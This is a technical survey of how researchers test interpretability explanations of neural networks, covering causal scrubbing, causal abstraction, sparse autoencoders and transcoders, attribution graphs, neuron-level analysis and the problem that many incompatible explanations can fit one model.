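The other test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Durs", an induction head attends to what followed "Durs" last time and predicts "ley". An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best.

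In the standard account of induction heads, the query and value come directly from the tokens, while the key comes from an earlier head that records the previous token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, on tokens where repetition tends to help prediction. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 nats. The scores below are shares of that increase, so they measure only the induction heads' contribution and aren't comparable with the parenthesis scores.

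| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave certain first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace that exemption with a simple rule for three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
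| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first improvement came from accounting for the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, so they change its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. The next improvement came from accounting for longer matches, because the induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage.

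The unscrubbed heads included some that match the current token to earlier copies of it. Exempting them raised the score to 91% but left their role unexplained. The researchers then found that three of these heads behave almost as if they attended only to the current token. Adding this claim to the hypothesis for the queries, while scrubbing the keys as before, lowered the score to 86% but made the hypothesis more specific. Treating the previous-token head differently around quotation marks and a few common words and punctuation marks added the final 3 points.

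In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 51% × 79% × 90% is 36%, and the measured score was 35%. Small errors therefore compound. If the pattern held for a larger circuit, ten parts that each recovered 97% would together recover only about 74%. This may be part of the reason detailed explanations do so badly on causal scrubbing, even when each piece looks nearly right.

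Redwood Research also described the experiment to some of the researchers who had proposed the standard account and asked them to predict the score. Their guesses were roughly in line with the actual 35%.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

A high score does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right. If two features always occur together in the dataset, a researcher who confuses them can't tell from the score, because both versions of the hypothesis permit the same swaps. The problem is milder when the features usually, but not always, occur together. An early version of claim 1 about the parenthesis checker omitted the check that the string starts with an open parenthesis. It still recovered 88%, so the mistake was not apparent from the score. Adding the check raised the score to 93%.

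A hypothesis can also look better because it omits a component that hurts the model's performance. Suppose three heads contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a logit difference of 3, and scrubbing a head reduces its average contribution to zero. A hypothesis that includes only the first head leaves a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model's, because the effects of omitting the other two heads cancel out. Omitting GPT-2 small's negative name movers can hide missing helpful heads in this way.

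Scrubbing sometimes helps a model by breaking up its errors. Suppose a model's output contains a random error with a variance of 1, and the researchers' graph splits it into two equal halves. Halves from the same input add up to the original error, but halves from different inputs partly cancel, which reduces the variance to 0.5. Similarly, in the parenthesis checker, sampling parts of one head's input separately raised a score from 77% to 84%, even though the researchers understood the model no better.

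Redwood Research also invented a game in which a false hypothesis gives the model information it doesn't have. The model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. In half the rounds, the easy ones, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one scores −1. In the other half, the hard ones, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points.

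Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the *correct* answer in hard rounds. In a hard round where the answer is 1, the algorithm can take the model's output from another hard round where the answer is 1 or from an easy round where the model guessed 1. Half the time, this replaces the model's "I don't know" with a correct answer worth 10 points. The average score over all rounds rises to about 2.63. A score so far above the real model's is a warning sign, but it might go unnoticed if the hypothesis also omitted something helpful, because that omission would lower the score.

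Mismatches can also cancel in the average, as they can in a faithfulness score. Suppose the right answer is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, but the model outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false claim that the model outputs the second bit, a researcher keeps that bit and randomizes the first, and the scrubbed model is also right half the time.

Some hypotheses are too coarse to distinguish between mechanisms. An interpretation with a single node for "sorts the list" scores the same whether the model uses quicksort or merge sort, because both produce the same output for a given input. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include the algorithm's steps as separate nodes.

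Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value for a feature, so it can't swap between inputs with values of 0.81 and 0.82. If a feature is so specific that only one text in the dataset has it, there is nothing to swap. The amount of computation can also grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. A graph with 20 layers of two nodes each, with every node connected to both nodes in the next layer, has about a million paths.

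### Letting an adversary add detail

As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add structure to a hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version permit it. If some addition changes the score considerably, the original omitted something important. These additions reduce the number of swaps because they use information that the original treated as irrelevant. The narrower claims discussed earlier permit more swaps because they treat less information as relevant.

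Applied to the examples above, the remedy gives mixed results:

| Problem | What the adversary adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted harmful head | The head that contributes −1 | The logit difference falls from 3 to 2 |
| Errors that break up | A requirement to take both halves from one input | The variance returns to 1 |
| Information the model doesn't have | Whether the round is easy or hard | The average score falls from 2.63 to 0.25 |
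| Mismatches that cancel in the average | The first bit, but only when the second bit is 1 | The error rate rises from 50% to 75% |
| Features that always occur together | The other feature | Nothing changes, because the same swaps remain |
| Same function, different algorithm | The steps of the real algorithm | Nothing changes, because the output was already right |

The adversary can expose the first four problems if it finds the right addition. Even a relevant addition can fail to reveal the mistake, though. In the two-bit example, adding the first bit for every input would leave the error rate at 50%. Only new data can separate features that always occur together. The algorithm example needs a narrower original claim, because the coarse one was true but not specific enough. Using an adversary further increases the computation needed, because every addition it tries requires another round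 of scrubbing.

Causal scrubbing allows the model's graph to be rewritten, which also creates an unsolved problem. An adversary might need to rewrite the graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research doesn't know how to combine the two. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Redwood Research suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, so it treats an explanation as an argument that later evidence could overturn, not as a proof.

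### Shlegeris's reassessment

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's eight authors, commented a few months after publication that claiming to know what "loss explained" meant had been a substantial mistake. Causal scrubbing gave scores such as 20% or 50%, but Shlegeris could not tell whether these meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. A score of 95% would have been easier to accept as "basically correct".

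Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail or distinguishing between two mechanisms that can produce the same output. Researchers could still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations. Shlegeris compared this to training language models to predict web text but judging them largely by how well they write.

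In a later, more pessimistic review, Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin". But the method had mainly contributed negative results, including mediocre scores on the IOI task, and these results led the team to abandon interpretability research. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or would, and wished the team had never tried. Shlegeris suggested that few others had adopted the method because it was annoying to implement, it made explanations look bad, and the field was not very focused on checking them.

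Lawrence Chan, another of the method's authors, agreed that low scores had discouraged people but pointed to several successful uses on small models. Chan had tested an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. Detailed explanations can therefore score well, at least when the model and task are simple.

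Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to circuits that identify the important parts of a model without describing what they compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the method's authors, had no strong opinion but thought it would depend on the model's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. In newer results, small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B nearly reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement. This does not contradict Shlegeris, because the ablation tests these circuits passed did not check what each neuron computes.

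Usefulness also differs from coverage. An explanation that covers 30% of a behavior might be enough to find inputs that make a model fail, while one that covers 95% might omit the part that causes the failure. Testing explanations on further tasks shows whether they are good enough for those tasks, but not how much of the behavior they leave unexplained.

Causal scrubbing has influenced later work mostly indirectly. It inspired ACDC, an automated method that finds circuits by testing a model's connections one at a time. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a page from Mechanistic Validity, a software toolkit for checking interpretability claims, includes a causal scrubbing test alongside activation patching.

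### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere developed a closely related approach called causal abstraction. An interpretation is a good causal abstraction of a model if intervening on the model has the effects that the interpretation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a common theory for much of the field, with causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis as special cases.

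The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, in which the experimenter performs activation patching on the model and also makes the corresponding change in the interpretation. The model and the interpretation should then produce the same output.

In the toy example, suppose the model runs on (8, 0, 4) and the experimenter replaces A's activation with the one from a run on (1, 2, 9). The first number in (1, 2, 9) is not greater than 3, so A's feature changes from true to false. B's feature is already false, so the interpretation predicts that D will change from true to false. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A's feature has different values on the two inputs.

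| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed swaps | Only between inputs with the same value for the feature | Between any two inputs |
| Prediction | Average behavior stays the same | The output changes as it does in the interpretation |
| Comparison | Averages over many inputs | Outputs on each input |
| Can one node have different values on different paths? | Yes | Not in the usual version |
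| Cost of one run, in the worst case | Exponential in the size of the interpretation | Proportional to the size of the graphs |

A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and fail a test using interchange interventions, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher claims that nodes A and B each store the entire input and that D gets its answer only from A's copy. Causal scrubbing can then swap activations only between identical inputs, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention could replace B's activation with one from a different input. The hypothesis predicts no effect, but if the model uses both nodes, the answer would sometimes change.

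Interchange interventions also detect the error in the two-bit example. The model outputs the first bit and the interpretation outputs the second, so they disagree whenever the bits differ, even before any swap. Causal scrubbing is stricter in other cases, such as when one component feeds into two others. Causal scrubbing can send each of the two a value from a different input, whereas an ordinary intervention sends both the same value. It can therefore reveal that the two paths need to carry matching information.

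The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter than comparing outputs. Let *τ* be a translation from the model's activations to the values in the interpretation. For every intervention *i*,

*τ*(model after *i*) = interpretation after *τ*(*i*)

This has to hold at every node of the interpretation. An interpretation with an invented step that never affects the answer could pass a test that compares only outputs, but it would fail the full definition. The definition is only as strict as the limits on *τ*, since a sufficiently complicated translation could perform the interpretation's computation itself.

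Both methods also depend on researchers to propose a match between the model and the interpretation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss a structure that the network has. In interchange intervention training, researchers avoid this search by choosing the interpretation and the match in advance, then training the network until swaps have the predicted effects. This can produce a network with a known structure, but it doesn't explain a network that was already trained without this method.

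## How much of a whole model a set of features recovers

Circuit tests start from a chosen task. Some researchers have instead tried to break everything a model represents into a long list of features, each standing for one concept. They then measure how well the model performs when only those features carry the information.

Researchers look for features because many neurons each seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

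### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI used on GPT-4:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

Here *x* is the model's activation for one token at one layer. The matrix *W*₁ gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *W*₂ stores a direction for each feature, and adding up the active ones gives the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to minimize the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. The error term, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct.

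A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, points out that a typical feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature back through an MLP layer becomes unmanageable. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features. It replaces the layer's computation, and its error term is the difference between the real and predicted outputs.

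Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active feature for each. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table that lists every possible activation without explaining any of them.

### Why 98% can hide a large loss

To score an autoencoder, researchers run the model, replace *x* with *x̂* at the chosen layer and run the later layers as usual. The resulting loss is used as the hypothesis loss in the formula for loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the loss after zeroing the same activation as the floor, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs *x* exactly scores 100%.

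Zeroing the residual stream deletes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so the loss used as the floor is extremely high. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats when intact, 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed, and 2.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats, or 98%. But 0.2 nats can be a big difference between language models. If each tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2 nats, the model with the autoencoder inserted is only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute. If its loss were 2.4, the score would still be 96%, but the model would be only as good as one trained with 1% of the compute.

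Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline with the layer's activations set to zero. They consider that number misleading and prefer a comparison based on training compute. GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

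Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the best autoencoders of the time typically left a model with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of its original compute. That was the loss from one autoencoder at one layer, and a study of circuits needs several. Neel Nanda replied that researchers often can't find the right scaling curve for a model, which makes the conversion difficult. The GPT-4 figure is also limited because Gao and colleagues gave the model only 64 tokens of context, which they acknowledge may be too short for its most interesting behavior.

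The compute comparison has not replaced the older score. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes a new type of autoencoder, still measures loss recovered against a zero-ablation baseline. Other work from 2025 and 2026 reports how often the model's top prediction stays the same, or the percentage rise in loss. Converting either measure into compute requires a scaling curve for that model, so it is hard to tell how far the field has moved from OpenAI's 10%.

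### What the error term contains

Part of the error comes from concepts that the dictionary is too small to include. A larger dictionary should reduce that part, but another part may remain at any size. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders and found that it fit much better with a term that does not depend on dictionary size. That term is about 20% of the error from always guessing the average activation when 32 features are active per token, and about 18% when 128 are active.

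Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder could be unstructured noise or some other structure. The difference matters for coverage because a structure that a sum of sparse features can't express would be a part of the model's computation that this approach misses, while noise that doesn't affect later layers needs no explanation. The fit can't distinguish the two because it measures distance between activations, not the effect on behavior.

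On some prompts, the error term makes up nearly all of the activity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, which the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost everything active on the scrambled words was error. They did not find this surprising, since the prompt was unlike typical text, but the features explained little about a prompt that a safety researcher would particularly want to understand.

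### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLP layers rather than just one. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They call the model with these substitutions a replacement model. Their best one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, but its top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time. Errors that look small at each layer compound on the way to the output. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text could be quite different.

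To study a single prompt, researchers can add the features' reconstruction error back at every layer and fix the attention patterns at their original values. This guarantees that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The useful measure is how much of the output depends on the errors.

They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Error nodes have no inputs, since nothing in the graph explains them. Two scores summarize the graph, after scaling the inputs to each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1:

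- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without starting at an error node.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78. Completeness gives credit for each step that is mostly explained, while an error early in a chain lowers the replacement score for everything after it.

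In one of Anthropic's example graphs, a cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. On the same prompt, separate transcoders for each layer score 0.78 and 0.37. They tend to produce longer chains, so errors can enter in more places.

The full graphs can have millions of edges, too many for people to read, so researchers prune the least influential nodes. Counting the pruned nodes as errors lowers the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the default graph of 55 nodes had 0.70, and one of 27 nodes had 0.58. The default graph's score best reflects what a researcher looking at the graph sees. Using it this way still assumes that the researcher has understood each feature correctly, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their descriptions of features are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature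 is active.

Both scores also omit attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. No error node marks this gap, so a graph can score well while missing the interesting part of the computation.

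This "completeness" has little in common with Wang and colleagues' criterion, which requires a circuit and the full model to behave alike after an experimenter removes any subset of the circuit from both. Anthropic's score involves no removal and covers only the features active on one prompt, so a backup that activates only after other components are removed would not appear in the graph or lower the score.

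Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs separately by intervening on features. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Perturbing the corrected model and the original in the same way produced fairly similar changes one layer later, but the changes diverged over further layers. A completeness of 0.80 therefore describes the replacement model, and the original may reach the same output in a somewhat different way.

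### Which concepts have a feature

A dictionary can lack features for things the model has learned about. In 2024, Anthropic researchers checked this with London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% in the largest autoencoder they had trained on it, which had 34 million features.

The missing borough features would hardly affect loss recovered. If a concept comes up once in a million tokens and lacking its feature raises the loss by 5 nats each time, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. Concept coverage therefore picks up gaps that an average over text hides, but somebody has to list the concepts first. A check on boroughs shows that the dictionary is incomplete, but it can't show what fraction of the model's concepts the dictionary covers, because there is no list of every concept a model represents.

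Gao and colleagues ran a broader check with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. They caution that the check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

It is also not always clear what counts as having a feature for a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The dictionary had many narrower features for saying "during" in particular contexts, so one could count the concept as covered many times or not at all.

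### Scoring the descriptions

When there are millions of features, researchers use language models to write the descriptions. One model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes an explanation, and another tries to predict the feature's activity from that explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores are stable enough to compare autoencoders.

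The researchers examined four scores. Simulation involves predicting the activation on each token, detection involves picking out the passages that activate the feature, fuzzing involves judging whether marked tokens fit the description, and purity measures whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept. The researchers varied one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features in the small model Pythia-160M. A share of 1 means that features keep exactly the same scores, while a share near 0 means that a feature's score doesn't help predict what it would get next time.

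| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

On both models they tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The second figure might be small only because the three types they compared are about equally easy to interpret. A more serious problem, shown in the first row of the table, is that drawing new passages from the same text changed which features looked best explained. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so a paper that reports only averages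 would not reveal this problem.

### Understanding neurons one at a time

By 2025 some researchers had lost confidence in describing whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Others went back to studying neurons, partly because keeping every neuron reproduces the model exactly, with no error term.

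Results on whether features beat neurons are mixed. On *MIB*, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and small neuron circuits can do well on a single task, such as subject-verb agreement in Llama. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that feature circuits in an image classifier were much more faithful than neuron circuits, averaging 94.1% compared with 61.4%.

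*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on these figures because they depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

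Related evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's program for research fellows that looks at what neurons add instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two prompts that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, the neuron adds "John".

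These shares of units don't translate into shares of behavior. A researcher who understands 900 of 1,000 neurons can account for only half of a model's behavior on a task if the other 100 neurons produce the other half. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton's and Cammarata's very different estimates could both be roughly right, since researchers could recognize the main job of nearly every neuron and still know little about how neurons combine to produce an answer.

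Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the loss depends on weak neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. A full account of the model's ordinary predictions might therefore need to cover only the strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

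The number of neurons that remain is still very large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise and counted the neurons they needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The post also found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out a block of neurons that runs on every token, and that including it raised the share kept to about 18%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompts used, while researchers study these models largely to anticipate how they behave in unexpected situations.

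A more direct test is to replace each feature's real activation with the one predicted from its description, then measure the model's loss. Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-2 small, using simple descriptions of the text patterns that trigger each feature. The descriptions explained more than statistics on which token tends to follow which, and larger dictionaries did better. The loss combines both kinds of coverage in one number, because it rises when a feature that matters has a poor description.

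Tigges and colleagues did something similar with neurons, simulating their activations from descriptions written by AI agents. Where a neuron was strongly active, the simulated activations undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating it as the best possible repair could. The rest of the model ran normally in this test. If every neuron were simulated at once, each would receive slightly wrong inputs, and the errors could compound as they did in Anthropic's replacement model.

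## Different explanations that pass the same test

A correct hypothesis should pass all the tests described so far, but many other hypotheses may pass them too. In Wang and colleagues' example of a model with two duplicate circuits, each circuit is perfectly faithful alone, so a researcher who found only one could not tell from its score that the other exists.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that enough data can single out the true values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard researchers have set. Two explanations of the same behavior are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

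### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute even this simple function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either holds. These two algorithms always give the same output through different intermediate steps.

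The network is small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons where swapping activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

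Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit passes if its answers are right, even if its output is weaker or stronger than the network's, and the 85 may include circuits that differ only by an unnecessary connection. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not identify a single explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Two different algorithms also matched the same network perfectly, and that conflict remains however the circuits are counted.

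### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The XOR matches tied each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Researchers usually allow looser matches, because a model may spread one quantity over many neurons. In distributed alignment search, they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then replace some of these coordinates with values from another input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

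The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
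- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network's layers and neurons can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input leaves a unique trace, a complicated enough map can identify the input and look up the algorithm's answer. Since some setting of the activations produces each output, the map can then supply the setting that produces this answer. This means the map runs the algorithm and the network only passes on the answer.

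Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which violate the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

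The maps scored poorly when the test prompts used names absent from the training prompts, so testing on new names would have exposed the false alignments. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a question of which maps can count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm. It notes that small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear representations, but that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps make sense when a researcher has reason to expect a linear representation, but they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be otherwise.

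Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a rotation can combine it with a direction in the model's activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *g* be the gender neuron, at −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let *n* be the number direction, at −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The rotated coordinates are proportional to *g* + *n* and *g* − *n*. For "The man next to the counter", they are −4 and −2. For "The woman next to the counter", the first coordinate is 2. Copying that value into the first sentence gives *g* + *n* = 2 and *g* − *n* = −2, so *g* = 0 and *n* = 2. The model now treats "man" as plural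 and continues with "are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although nothing in the model uses the gender neuron.

Pretrained models have directions that separate inputs without affecting the output in question, even though no neurons were added for this purpose. The researchers found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map therefore rules out many false matches, but not all. Even a true match may not show where each step takes place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without revealing which part of the network represents which variable.

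### Several circuits for one task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for more than one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty whenever the search reused connections it had already chosen. Two of the resulting circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. The paper concludes that one task can have many separate mechanisms, all active in normal use.

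The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Accuracy is a lenient measure, and a search that chooses among tens of thousands of connections to maximize it might assemble a solution that the intact model doesn't use. Removing either circuit also lowers accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level expected from guessing between the two names. If the circuits were independent routes to the answer, removing one should leave the other working, unless the few connections they share are vital.

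Different search methods also find different circuits, even when the search doesn't penalize overlap. Li and Subramani compared circuits by Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an index of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

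*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences mean that the model is computing something different. The model's task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set. For each of these five conditions, they ran three circuit searches in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. The index was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for repeated searches within one band.

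The researchers then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one condition. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition's words and by 73.3 points on the other words. Across the five models, the gain on the other words was 81–97% of the gain on that condition's words, so connections that looked specialized for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

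A test that never detects different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers also built a case where the mechanisms differ. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule.

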